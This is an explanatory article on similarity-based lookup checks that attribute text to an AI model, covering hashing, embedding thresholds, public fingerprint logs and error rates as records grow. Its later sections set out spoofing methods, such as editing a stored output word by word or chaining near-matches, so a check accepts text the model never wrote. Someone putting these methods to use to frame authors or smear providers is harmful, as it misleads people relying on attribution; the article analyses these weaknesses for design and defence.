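# How similarity-based checks for AI-generated text can be made to accept text the model never wrote

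## Why providers might check a text against their models' past outputs

A provenance check for text tests whether a particular AI model wrote a particular text. Companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can build one by storing what the model writes and searching it, which is one of the simplest methods. The search has to allow for small differences because people edit what they copy, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance to make the check accept a text the model never wrote.

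Suppose a student writes every word of an essay, and a teacher pastes it into such a tool. The tool finds a stored output that is close enough and reports that the model generated the essay. This can happen even when the tool works as designed. For example, a classmate may have asked the model to repeat the essay the night before, so it was stored as an output.

The case is invented, and a teacher would have trouble doing this in late 2026. OpenAI's public checker supports images, audio files and PDFs, and its listed signals are signed file metadata and watermarks, not matches with stored outputs. On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the big companies were still struggling to let people check texts at all. But researchers have built a lookup of past outputs, and the European Union's code of practice on marking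 AI content lists this method as an option.

### Classifiers, watermarks and lookup

Schools and editors today mostly use detectors that are trained classifiers. A developer collects many human texts and many AI texts and trains a separate model to tell them apart from the wording alone. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples of habits such software can pick up, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and a fondness for the word "quietly". A classifier's great advantage is that it needs no help from the company whose model it is meant to detect. Its drawback is that it returns only a number, with no evidence that a student could inspect. Goldbach, a former builder of plagiarism software, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a copied paragraph had a source and a date, whereas AI text has no source to match.

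How often classifiers wrongly accuse people depends a lot on the product and the year. Goldbach cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Newer products seem to do much better. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, ran the commercial classifier Pangram on 278 student responses from before the launch of ChatGPT, and it flagged none of them, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 1 percent. Individual disputes continue. deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a reader who accused him of using AI because Pangram rated part of an old post, which he says he wrote himself, as entirely AI-written with high confidence.

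A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider places in the model's word choices. A model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would fit, such as "grey" or "overcast" after "the weather was cold and". Normally a random number determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, that number is computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone who holds the key can recompute the numbers and check how well the text agrees with them.

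Anthropic acknowledges that short passages, factual statements and code carry little of a watermark's pattern, because they often leave little choice of the next word. Editing also weakens the pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark is detected in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (a token is a word or a piece of one), but in 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

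In a lookup, the provider keeps a record of its models' past outputs, or of short codes computed from them, and searches it for the submitted text. This doesn't rely on style or hidden patterns. Plagiarism software works the same way, except that it searches published sources instead of model outputs.

### The case for keeping a record

The idea entered the policy debate in July 2023, when *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that companies should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a new model's output before releasing the model. After release, they would have to offer the detector to the public free of charge, with measures such as rate limits (caps on the number of queries) to hinder misuse.

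*Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (2023), the journal version, followed in October. Knott and colleagues wanted the law to demand a reliable mechanism without naming a technique, so their proposal does not require anyone to log outputs. But they clearly liked the idea. After discussing watermarks and statistical features, they described running an ordinary plagiarism detector on a private log of everything the model generates, and wrote that this method "needs more attention". Krishna and colleagues had recently demonstrated it for text, and Knott and colleagues added that the large AI companies already have huge expertise in search.

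It is easy to see the appeal. Lookup works even if AI text looks exactly like human text. Knott and colleagues expected detectors that rely on the content alone to weaken quickly, because a model that imitates people better leaves fewer patterns to find. Lookup also leaves the output unchanged. The model writes whatever it would have written anyway, and a block of code is as easy to find in the record as a poem. And a hit points to something definite, a particular stored output, which is close to the kind of evidence whose loss Goldbach regrets. (If the log is private, of course, only the provider can look at it.)

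However, storing past outputs costs money and raises privacy concerns, because the record includes text that users would not want anyone to keep. Each record also covers only one provider, and text from a model that someone runs on their own computer may not be in any record.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers to make generated text detectable, which is part of what Knott and colleagues asked for. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, describes how to comply. Pedreschi, the second author of the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group responsible for the providers' section. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic,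 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026).

The first draft of the code required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. In the final code, logging is an optional supplement that may be appropriate for text, but it is not enough on its own. The code requires watermarks for plain text of 200 tokens or more. Companies that log must record only outputs, let users control what is logged and for how long, and delete entries that have served their purpose. A European log would therefore be incomplete, and failing to find a text in it would be weak evidence that the model didn't write it, but the attackers discussed here want the lookup to report a match.

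### Why an exact match is too strict

The strictest lookup uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit code. The same text always gives the same code, and two different texts will practically never share one by accident. The function is also designed so that nobody should be able to find two texts that do. A provider could therefore store only the codes of its models' outputs, then check a submitted text by computing its code and looking for it in the list. This takes little computation and protects users' privacy fairly well.

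The codes can't show that two texts are nearly the same. The sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a SHA-256 code beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added at the end, the code begins ef537f25. Any change, whether one comma or a whole new text, flips about half of the 256 bits on average. Cryptographers want this behaviour because, if similar texts had similar codes, an attacker could work towards a desired code by making small edits and keeping those that brought the code closer.

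A single changed comma is therefore enough to make the check miss a match, and this can happen without any attempt to cheat. Word processors swap straight quotation marks for curly ones, and line breaks disappear when text moves from a chat window into an email. Designers can fix the mildest of these failures by stripping out punctuation, capitals and spacing before they compute the hash, but one changed word still breaks the match. They can also hash each sentence separately, so that an edit affects only the sentence it changes, but a paraphrasing tool changes every sentence.

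Providers therefore have a reason to use a near-match check, which attributes a text to a model if it is similar enough to one of that model's stored outputs. The European Commission's code adds another reason, because it requires a signatory's marking and detection methods to keep working together after what it calls typical processing, as far as technically feasible. For text, this includes replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. A provider that wants its lookup to help meet this standard has to make it quite tolerant of such changes.

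### Evasion, spoofing and error rates

Evasion means making AI text pass as human, as when a student runs a chatbot's essay through a paraphraser. Spoofing means making a check attribute a text to a model that did not write it, as when someone arranges for an honest essay to come back as a match. A near-match check that tolerates more edits is harder to evade but easier to spoof, because more texts that the model never wrote will count as matches.

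In 2023 most of the worry was about evasion. Knott and colleagues discuss attacks on detectors as attempts to escape detection, and they cite as an advantage of logging that it seemed to resist paraphrasing better than watermarks did. The 2026 code also covers spoofing, because signatories have to test whether their methods can detect that someone has altered a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content", though the wording refers to marks and not records.

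The usual measures of a detector's quality do not capture spoofing. There are two of them. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a check wrongly attributes to the model. The detection rate is the share of the model's texts that it correctly attributes, and it means little unless one also knows the false positive rate, because a check that always answers yes would detect everything. (Some authors report the misses instead: *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* uses the false negative rate, the share of AI text that a detector classifies as human.)

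Suppose a check detects 80 percent of the essays a model wrote and wrongly flags 1 percent of those students wrote, roughly what Rijo reports for OpenAI's watermark. If the model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and students wrote the other 900, the check catches 80 and wrongly flags 9, so about a tenth of the flagged essays are false positives. If the model wrote only 20 of the 1,000, a check with the same error rates catches 16 and wrongly flags about 10, so students wrote more than a third of the flagged essays.

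Both rates describe ordinary texts, which nobody chose with the check in mind. A spoofer, however, can try one version after another until the check accepts one, or submit a text he already knows is in the record. A near-match check could have a false positive rate of one in a million on honest essays and still fail to stop any spoofer. A low published false positive rate is therefore not evidence that the check resists spoofing.

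### Who gains from a false yes

The most obvious motive, as in the teacher's case, is to accuse a human author. Such an accusation can cost the author money. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) mentions that people credit Pangram's classifier with helping to sink a lucrative book deal. No one appears to have said that the result was spoofed, but it suggests how much harm a positive result can do. NPR (2025) reported that Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, warns them not to act against a student on its result alone. A match from a provider's own record would probably carry more weight than a classifier's score, because it comes from the company that runs the model and seems to show that the company has the text on file.

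Somebody might also want to embarrass the provider. They could get its tool to attribute to its model a paragraph that libels a politician, or medical advice that includes a lethal dose. The company would then have to argue in public that its checker was wrong. The European code makes this more awkward because signatories have to let users download a detection result in digitally signed form, with a timestamp and a hash of the submitted text. The signature would prove that the tool gave that result for that exact text, but not that the result was right, and many readers will miss the difference.

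Someone might also want to disown a genuine text. For example, an executive whose email leaks could get a checker to attribute it to a chatbot, which would give her an official-looking reason to call it a fake. This defence is weaker than it looks, because many people send emails that a chatbot drafted, and she could have done the same. It might still hold for a few days, which is sometimes long enough for her purposes.

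An attacker who wants to embarrass a provider has an easier task than the accuser or the executive. Any sufficiently harmful text will do, so he can start with something the model really wrote and change as little as possible. The accuser and the executive need the check to accept an essay or email that already exists, more or less as it stands.

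## How a near-match check turns a text into a yes or a no

A near-match check converts a submitted text into numbers, finds the stored output whose numbers are closest, and returns yes if the two sets of numbers are close enough. The provider decides how to compute the numbers and how close they must be. These decisions largely determine which texts not written by the model will also get a yes.

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version of the near-match check that later work builds on.

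### The decision rule

The provider first builds the record, which users can't see. Each time the model answers a prompt, the provider's system saves the output and runs it through an encoder, a program that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. If the encoder is a neural network, the list is called an embedding, and developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

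When someone submits a text, the check runs it through the same encoder and compares the resulting list of numbers with the stored lists. It usually treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To calculate the cosine, the check multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

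The check then keeps only the highest cosine, which is its similarity score. If yᵢ is the stored output number i, y′ the submitted text, f the encoder and T the threshold, the check answers yes when

max over i of cos(f(y′), f(yᵢ)) > T

An exact copy of a stored output scores 1, so the check accepts it at any threshold T below 1. An edited copy usually scores slightly lower. Lowering T makes the check accept more edited copies, but also more human texts that happen to resemble a stored output.

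Because only the highest cosine counts, one close entry is enough for a yes. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, formalise this by giving each entry a neighbourhood, which consists of the entry and every text within a chosen distance of it. The check accepts any text in at least one neighbourhood, so all the neighbourhoods together make up its acceptance region. With a fixed threshold, a new entry can enlarge this region but never shrink it. A human essay that gets a no in March may get a yes in June because someone has since asked the model a similar question.

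Krishna and colleagues needed about one second to compare a text with every entry in a record of 15 million outputs on an ordinary 14-core processor. They estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's output at 2023 levels would take 130 seconds, and that storing its text would take 5 terabytes. A provider could speed this up with an approximate search that looks only at the most promising part of the record. Such a search sometimes overlooks the closest entry, which makes the score too low. It can therefore cause missed outputs but not false matches, provided the check computes the exact score of the entry it finds.

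Song and Shahabi also point out that some services, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, promise not to retain customers' prompts or responses, so no record could include text generated there.

### Comparing words and comparing meanings

Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of measuring closeness. One was BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that search engines use to find documents for a query. It scores each stored output by the words shared with the submitted text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the record, so "photosynthesis" counts for far more than "because".

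BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, so it is hard to set one threshold for all texts. Krishna and colleagues therefore used BM25 only to find the best candidate, then scored its word overlap with the submitted text from 0 to 1. This F1 score combines the share of the submitted text's words that occur in the stored output with the share of the stored output's words that occur in the submitted text. If two 300-word texts have 270 words in common, both shares are 0.9 and so is the score. Word order and meaning don't affect the score, so replacing "approved" with "rejected" lowers it exactly as much as replacing "approved" with "passed".

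The other measure was the cosine between embeddings from P-SP, an encoder that its developers trained on a large collection of paraphrases. To interpret its scores, Krishna and colleagues used several English translations of the same foreign novels. Two translations of the same paragraph, which are paraphrases by different people, scored 0.76 on average, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored only 0.09. A threshold almost anywhere in the middle of that range should separate most paraphrases from texts that merely share a subject.

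In a test by Krishna and colleagues, BM25, a formula that counts words, detected paraphrased text better than P-SP, an encoder that measures meaning, though one would expect the opposite. They stored 3,000 long answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and had a paraphrasing program rewrite them heavily, changing words and the order of the content. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the check found 96.2 percent of the rewritten answers with BM25 and 85.1 percent with P-SP.

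The difference between P-SP and BM25 grew when the record contained other answers to the same questions. For GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, P-SP found 87.7 percent of the heavy paraphrases when the record held only that model's answers, but 75.4 percent after Krishna and colleagues added answers from two other models. BM25 fell only from 97.8 to 95.2 percent. This is probably because answers to the same question tend to mean much the same thing, whoever writes them, while even a heavy paraphrase keeps many of the original's names, numbers and technical terms.

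### The test on 15 million outputs

That record held only 3,000 answers, and Krishna and colleagues called this a toy experiment. For a more realistic one, they used passages generated by the language model T5-XXL, 15 million in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. They discarded passages shorter than 50 tokens and rewrote 2,000 of the rest with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model they had built. Then they set the threshold so that 1 percent of human-written passages would count as matches. With BM25, the check found 97.3 percent of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4 percent of the paraphrased Wikipedia passages.

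These were excellent results for 2023. In the smaller test on answers from GPT-2 XL, heavy paraphrasing cut the detection rate of a watermark from 100 to 55.8 percent. It cut the rate of DetectGPT, a detector based on the probability a model assigns to a text, from 74.9 to 7.6 percent. These drops help explain why Knott and colleagues thought that lookup deserved more attention.

The check worked poorly on short texts. With a record of 2 million outputs, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of the paraphrased passages that Krishna and colleagues had cut to 20 tokens, about one sentence. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at around 50 tokens. A single sentence shares most of its words with many stored outputs, so the threshold has to be high to reject human sentences, and few paraphrased sentences score above it.

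The test also used only one round of paraphrasing. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) cut detection to about 60 percent by paraphrasing each output five times in a row.

*SEFD* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tries to counter such chains by updating the record as texts come in. Its system combines the highest cosine with the score of an ordinary detector. If a submitted text has a cosine of at least 0.85 with some entry but the ordinary detector rates it as human, the system replaces the entry with the submitted text. The next paraphrase in the chain then has a closer entry to match. After three rounds, DetectGPT alone found almost nothing, while the combined system's performance declined much more slowly. But the rule seems dangerous for a provider that wants to use its record as evidence, because the record then includes submitted texts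 that the model may not have written.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied the same kind of comparison to other collections of text. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) detects AI-written scientific peer reviews by having a model write its own review of the manuscript and computing the cosine between that review and the suspicious one. If the cosine is above a learned threshold, the result is a yes. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares reviews by the claims they make, and its classifier correctly identified 91.18 percent of fully AI-written reviews. *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) searches a store of both human and AI texts for similar passages. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it was up to 37 percentage points more accurate than earlier detectors that also show users the reasons for a decision.

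All these methods estimate whether a text resembles what AI systems tend to write, whereas a provider's lookup searches for a particular output. No one seems to have published a test of such a lookup on a larger record than the one from 2023. Krishna and colleagues thought a test with billions of entries would probably need a provider's own data.

### A public log of fingerprints

When the record is private, outsiders have to trust the provider's result. The provider could deny that its model wrote something harmful, or report a match that does not exist. In *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, Brimhall, Weller and colleagues (2024) proposed a design that makes both harder. In a waterlog, the provider adds a fingerprint of every output to a log that others can inspect and that nobody can change without being noticed.

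The fingerprint comes from SimHash, a method Moses Charikar published in 2002. The designer first draws a fixed set of random directions in the embedding space, in this case 1,024. For each direction, SimHash outputs a 1 if the text's embedding points more along it than against it and a 0 otherwise, which gives a 1,024-bit code.

Two embeddings get different bits for a given direction only if the plane at right angles to that direction passes between them. For a random direction, the probability of this is the angle between the embeddings divided by 180 degrees, or by π if one measures in radians. The probability that a bit agrees is therefore

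p = 1 − arccos(c)/π

where c is the cosine of the two embeddings. At a cosine of 0.9 the angle is about 0.451 radians (26 degrees), and 0.451/π is about 0.144. Each bit then agrees with a probability of about 0.856, and about 147 of the 1,024 bits differ. The exact number depends on the random directions, with a standard deviation of about 11 bits. Embeddings at right angles would differ in about 512 bits.

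SimHash gives similar embeddings similar hashes, whereas adding one full stop to a text flips about half the bits of its SHA-256 hash. The number of differing bits gives a good estimate of the angle between two embeddings, so a limit on that number works like the threshold T. To accept texts with a cosine as low as 0.9, a designer has to allow about 147 differing bits, and somewhat more to account for chance.

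The log is a Merkle tree. A cryptographic hash function combines the entries in pairs, then combines the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes along the path from the entry to the root, and anyone can recompute the root from them. For a log with two billion entries, the proof needs about 31 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. Web browsers rely on similar logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

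Next to each fingerprint, the provider stores a commitment to details such as the prompt and the user's identity. The commitment hides these details until the provider reveals them, and the provider can't change them after making it. The user receives the proofs with the output and can complain if they are wrong. Brimhall and colleagues also use the order of the entries to argue that framing a text is difficult.

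This type of log can look up only exact values, but an edited text rarely has exactly the same fingerprint as the original. Brimhall and colleagues therefore choose 478 different selections of 31 bits from the fingerprint. They round each selection to the nearest valid word of an error-correcting code, which often removes a one-bit difference, and look up the result. An entry counts as a match if it turns up in at least 304 of the 478 lookups.

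They tested the design on outputs of two models that were already old, GPT-2 and OPT-13B. The models continued passages from Wikipedia and answered questions from an internet forum. They then altered the outputs by replacing half the words with synonyms, misspelling half the words, or having DIPPER paraphrase the whole text. The waterlog detected all the unaltered outputs. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected the following percentages of the altered ones:

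| Model and task | Synonyms | Misspellings | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 96.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, questions | 88.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 91.7 | 86.3 | 88.4 |
| OPT-13B, questions | 79.4 | 82.4 | 87.7 |

In all twelve cases, the waterlog did better than the watermark that Brimhall and colleagues compared it with. After paraphrasing, the watermark's rates were between 63.7 and 71.2 percent. The synonym figures may be a little too high for both methods, because GPT-4o, which chose the synonyms, did not replace every word it was supposed to. The waterlog lost its advantage when they deleted the beginning of a text. Both methods still worked well until about half the text was gone, but beyond that the waterlog was clearly worse, because what remained no longer meant the same as the whole.

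The proofs establish that a certain fingerprint is in the log and has not changed since the provider put it there. But the check still relies on similarity to decide whether the submitted text produced that fingerprint, as it would with a private record.

### What happens as the record grows

Every additional entry is another chance for a human text to match by accident. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a human essay has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any particular entry, independently of all the others. Krishna and colleagues assumed 5 million queries a day for a popular service. After two days the record holds 10 million entries, and about 1 percent of human essays match one of them. After a year it holds almost two billion, and the share of essays with at least one false match is

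1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(2,000,000,000) ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86

or about 86 percent. To get back to 1 percent, the provider would have to raise the threshold until the chance per entry was about one in 200 billion. Five million queries a day was a conservative figure even in 2023. Krishna and colleagues also cite two billion visits to ChatGPT a month, and at one output per visit the record would reach two billion entries in a month.

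The one-in-a-billion chance is invented, and treating matches as independent is a simplification. Stored outputs cluster around popular subjects. With two billion entries, texts would still average two false matches each, but an essay on the causes of the First World War might have hundreds and a letter about a family holiday none. Because the false matches would be concentrated in fewer texts, less than 86 percent of texts would match something. The errors would mainly affect people writing about popular subjects, as most students do for homework.

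He and colleagues saw a small version of this. When they combined lookup with a watermark, their system found 90.7 percent of paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers when the record started empty, but only 85.0 percent when it already held a fifth of the model's answers. They mostly blame their small, fast encoder. Human answers and stored answers to the same question shared many terms, and the encoder could rate them as close even when they were not paraphrases.

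The type of encoder matters more as the record gets larger. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, found that embedding search loses accuracy faster than word-based search as the number of documents rises, and that embeddings with fewer dimensions produce more false positives. This fits the advantage of BM25 over P-SP, although they studied ordinary document search, not AI-text detection.

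Brimhall and colleagues calculated how many waterlog entries would turn up by accident. With about 8 million new outputs a day and evenly spread fingerprints, the 478 lookups for one query would return about 60 entries for each day of the log, or 21,900 for a year. Requiring an entry to appear in 304 of the lookups should remove practically all of these, because an accidental hit usually appears in just one. Clustered fingerprints are harder to deal with, and in the extreme case where all outputs have the same fingerprint, every search returns the entire log.

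Krishna and colleagues were still optimistic, and had reasons to be. The longer two texts are, the less likely they are to agree throughout by chance. The check also compares a text with one stored output at a time. A human essay on a popular subject may share its first point with one output and its second with another, but a single output is much less likely to contain all of its points. BM25 is a fairly basic search method, and better ones combine meaning with shared words. An unaltered output will also always score 1, however large the record grows.

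Their measurements partly support this. As the record grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, they adjusted the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1 percent, so the effect of growth appears in the detection rate. That rate fell only from 98.3 to 97.3 percent for book passages, but from 90.0 to 80.4 percent for Wikipedia passages. If each further fifteenfold increase lowered the rate by the same number of points, a check against two billion entries, 133 times as many as 15 million, would still find over 95 percent of paraphrased book passages but only about 63 percent of Wikipedia passages. This is a crude extrapolation, and better encoders could change it a lot.

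A simpler remedy for some uses is to search fewer outputs. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher search only those generated while students had the assignment. At 5 million outputs a day, two weeks produce 70 million entries, and in the idealised calculation the share of essays with a false match drops from 86 to about 7 percent. That is still far too high for a disciplinary case, but correcting it would take a much smaller increase in the threshold.

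Some false matches will occur at any threshold. Language models can reproduce famous texts from their training data, and if one has reproduced the Gettysburg Address, the record contains Lincoln's speech. The check will attribute the speech to the model with a perfect score. Krishna and colleagues propose also searching the training data and treating a text that appears in both places as memorised.

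### Why designers lower the threshold

As its record grows, a provider needs a higher threshold to keep human texts out, but it needs a lower one to catch edited output. If it set the threshold for P-SP at 0.95, for example, the check would accept exact and lightly edited copies but miss most paraphrases, since even two careful translations of the same paragraph average only 0.76. Students could then hide their use of a chatbot by running the text through a paraphrasing tool once. The European code calls for providers' methods to withstand such paraphrasing where feasible.

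Krishna and colleagues write that a provider has to find the right threshold by experiment, for its own record, encoder and type of text. In practice researchers run the check on a sample of human texts, set an acceptable false positive rate, usually 1 percent, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. This is sensible for catching paraphrases, because any higher threshold would miss more of them and prevent only a few more false positives.

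It also makes the acceptance region as large as the sample of human texts allows. If a stored output has 300 words and the check requires a word overlap of 0.9, someone who replaces ten of the words with words that are not in the original gets a score of about 0.97. With five possible replacements for each word, there are more than 10²⁵ ways to make ten such changes, and the check accepts all the resulting texts. Many are nonsense, but some read well and say something quite different from the original. These texts barely affect the measured false positive rate, because almost none will ever turn up in a sample of human writing.

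## Editing a real output toward a chosen text

The easiest way to get a false text accepted is to edit a real output. Anyone with an account can ask the model a question and receive an output, which is added to the record and so scores a perfect 1. An attacker can then change as many of its words as they like, as long as the check still accepts the result.

### Why a threshold cannot separate honest edits from dishonest ones

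The check accepts every text that is close enough to a stored output. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) gives a definition for watermarks that suits a lookup just as well. A text that an attacker produces should pass if and only if it is close to one of the outputs he has received from the model, where the designer decides what counts as close. Under this definition, small edits don't break the attribution, and the attacker can't get a text accepted if it is far from everything the model gave him.

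Ordinary digital signatures are stricter, because they treat any altered text as a forgery. Lin and colleagues chose not to use this standard because it would rule out every edited copy. But under their definition, a text that differs from a real output by one malicious word isn't a forgery. They acknowledge that a text can be close to an output and still not warrant attribution to the model, and they doubt that any single rule for closeness could get all such cases right.

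No similarity threshold can reliably separate legitimate corrections from malicious edits. Suppose the model writes a leaflet telling patients to take a tablet twice a day, and a pharmacist corrects "twice" to "once". The model still wrote nearly all of the leaflet, so the check should accept it. Now suppose the model correctly wrote "once" and an attacker changes it to "twice". The check compares the same two texts in both cases. Word overlap and cosine similarity give the same score whichever text is the recorded output, so any threshold that accepts the pharmacist's correction also accepts the attacker's change.

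Paraphrasing programs change the meaning too, even when nobody intends it. Krishna and colleagues asked annotators to compare outputs with DIPPER's paraphrases of them. One output mentioned that the stairway of the Great Pyramid of Cholula, in Mexico, had moved in the 19th century and returned in the 20th. In DIPPER's version, the entire pyramid had moved and returned. The annotator rated the paraphrase 3 out of 5 and commented that it "massively changes the meaning". A provider that wants to catch paraphrases like this one also has to accept the same change when someone makes it on purpose.

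The size of an edit depends on the measure. A designer could look for a measure that puts "once" and "twice" far apart, although current sentence embeddings often miss such shifts, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025). That measure would also reject the pharmacist's correction.

### Fixed and growing records

If a check compares texts word by word and accepts any text that matches at least 80 words of a stored 100-word output, an attacker can replace 20 words of that output and still pass. Replacing 40 would leave only 60 matches, so the edited text would fail.

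Replacing the words gradually doesn't help him. If he replaces one word a day, only 79 words match on the 21st day and the text fails the check, because each version is compared with the stored original, not with the previous day's version.

If every accepted version joins the record, however, the attacker can replace the whole text in steps. His first version shares 80 words with the original. Once that version is in the record, his second only has to share 80 words with the first, so it can share as few as 60 with the original. The third can share 40, the fourth 20 and the fifth none. The check then attributes the fifth version to the model, although the attacker chose every word. Requiring 95 matching words would make this take 20 rounds, which is a small obstacle if a program does the editing.

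Most designs don't let an attacker add edited outputs to the record directly. The record that Krishna and colleagues describe grows constantly, but only with the model's outputs, so the attacker would have to get the model to output the edited versions, for example by asking it to proofread them. SEFD, by He and colleagues, is more exposed because it replaces a stored entry with a close submitted text that an ordinary detector rates as human. The detector may well give that rating to text a person has edited by hand, and a long enough series of such edits could replace the model's output in the record with the attacker's text.

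He et al. wanted to follow a text through repeated paraphrasing, but that also changes its meaning. Krishna et al. decided against running DIPPER repeatedly on its own output because the result would drift too far from the original meaning. After a few rounds, such a text no longer matches a fixed record of the model's output. If the record is updated to follow the text, the check may keep attributing it to the model long after it has stopped resembling anything the model wrote.

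The point at which an edited text stops being the model's is partly a philosophical question. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), named after the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, argues that who counts as the author of a paraphrase depends on the use. The original author is still the author if ideas matter most, but there is a case for the paraphraser if style matters most, as it does for many detectors. The attacker's fifth version is easier to judge, since neither its words nor its ideas need to come from the model.

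### Chains of near matches

The five-round attack works because similarity is not transitive. A can be similar to B and B to C while A and C have nothing in common. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this with a picture of a cat that gradually turns into a dog, with each step well within the system's criteria for a near-duplicate.

People who prepare training data for language models also have to deal with such chains. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) breaks documents into sequences of five characters and estimates what share of all the sequences in a pair of documents occurs in both. It links pairs that reach 80 percent, groups documents that are linked directly or indirectly into a cluster, and keeps one document per cluster. If all the documents contain equally many sequences, up to one ninth of them can change at each link,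 so the two ends of a chain of nine links may have no sequence in common. This does little damage in data cleaning, where the worst outcome is a missing document.

For embeddings, one can calculate how far a chain can get. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) uses the fact that angles obey the triangle inequality: the angle between A and C is at most the angle between A and B plus the angle between B and C. At a threshold of 0.9, a single step can span up to 25.8 degrees. Two steps in the same direction span 51.7 degrees, which lowers the cosine to

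0.9 × 0.9 − √(1 − 0.9²) × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

After three steps the angle is 77.5 degrees (a cosine of 0.22), and the fourth step takes it past 90 degrees. Unrelated texts tend to be about 90 degrees apart. In the test by Krishna and colleagues, for example, random paragraphs from the same novel had an average cosine of 0.09, which corresponds to about 85 degrees. Four chained steps can therefore lead to a text unrelated to the original output.

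Lower thresholds make the chain shorter:

| Threshold | Largest angle of one step | Lowest cosine after two steps | Steps needed to pass 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.805 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.620 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 31.8° | 0.445 | 3 |
| 0.76 | 40.5° | 0.155 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 60.0° | −0.500 | 2 |

SEFD updates its record at 0.85, and 0.76 is the average score of two translations of the same paragraph.

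These step counts are minimums. They assume that every edit goes as far as the limit allows in exactly the right direction, and there may be no readable text at the point where an edit should land. Random edits would take many more steps. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step at the 0.9 limit multiplies the cosine with the original by about 0.9 on average, so reaching 0.09 would take about 23 steps. An attacker with a target text can do better by replacing the output's sentences one at a time with sentences from the target, since each replacement will usually bring the text closer to it.

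A provider can prevent chaining by recording where each chain began. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) does something like this for hospital notes. Its algorithm compares the root documents of two groups before joining them, which guarantees a minimum similarity between any two documents in a cluster. But the clusters depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the notes, and some similar pairs end up in different clusters. A provider could store each variant with a link to the model's original output and require a submitted text to be close to both. In the 100-word example, this would again limit the attacker to 20 words, but the same limit would apply to an honest user who edits a text over several rounds.

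### Crowded records and partial matches

Even if nothing the attacker writes enters the record, he can sometimes change more than 20 words. Suppose the record holds two 100-word answers to the same question, A and B, which agree in 60 places. The attacker starts with A and replaces 20 of the 40 differing words with the words from B. The check would accept the result as a copy of either answer. Replacing the other 20 turns the text into B. He can then change 20 of the words that A and B share, which produces a text that differs from A in 60 places, and the check will have accepted every version along the way.

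He could have started with B. He should start with whichever stored output is closest to the text he wants. On a popular subject, a record with billions of entries may contain one that is quite close. He can't search the record himself, but he can ask the model the same question a thousand times and pick the closest answer.

Checks that accept partial matches allow much more editing. Providers have reason to accept partial matches, since many people copy half of an answer and write the rest themselves. Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2023 with BM25 and a record of 2 million passages. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the check recognised 86.2 percent of texts that contained half an output and 94.7 percent of texts that combined halves of two outputs. The rate dropped to 56.1 percent when the combined halves were paraphrased.

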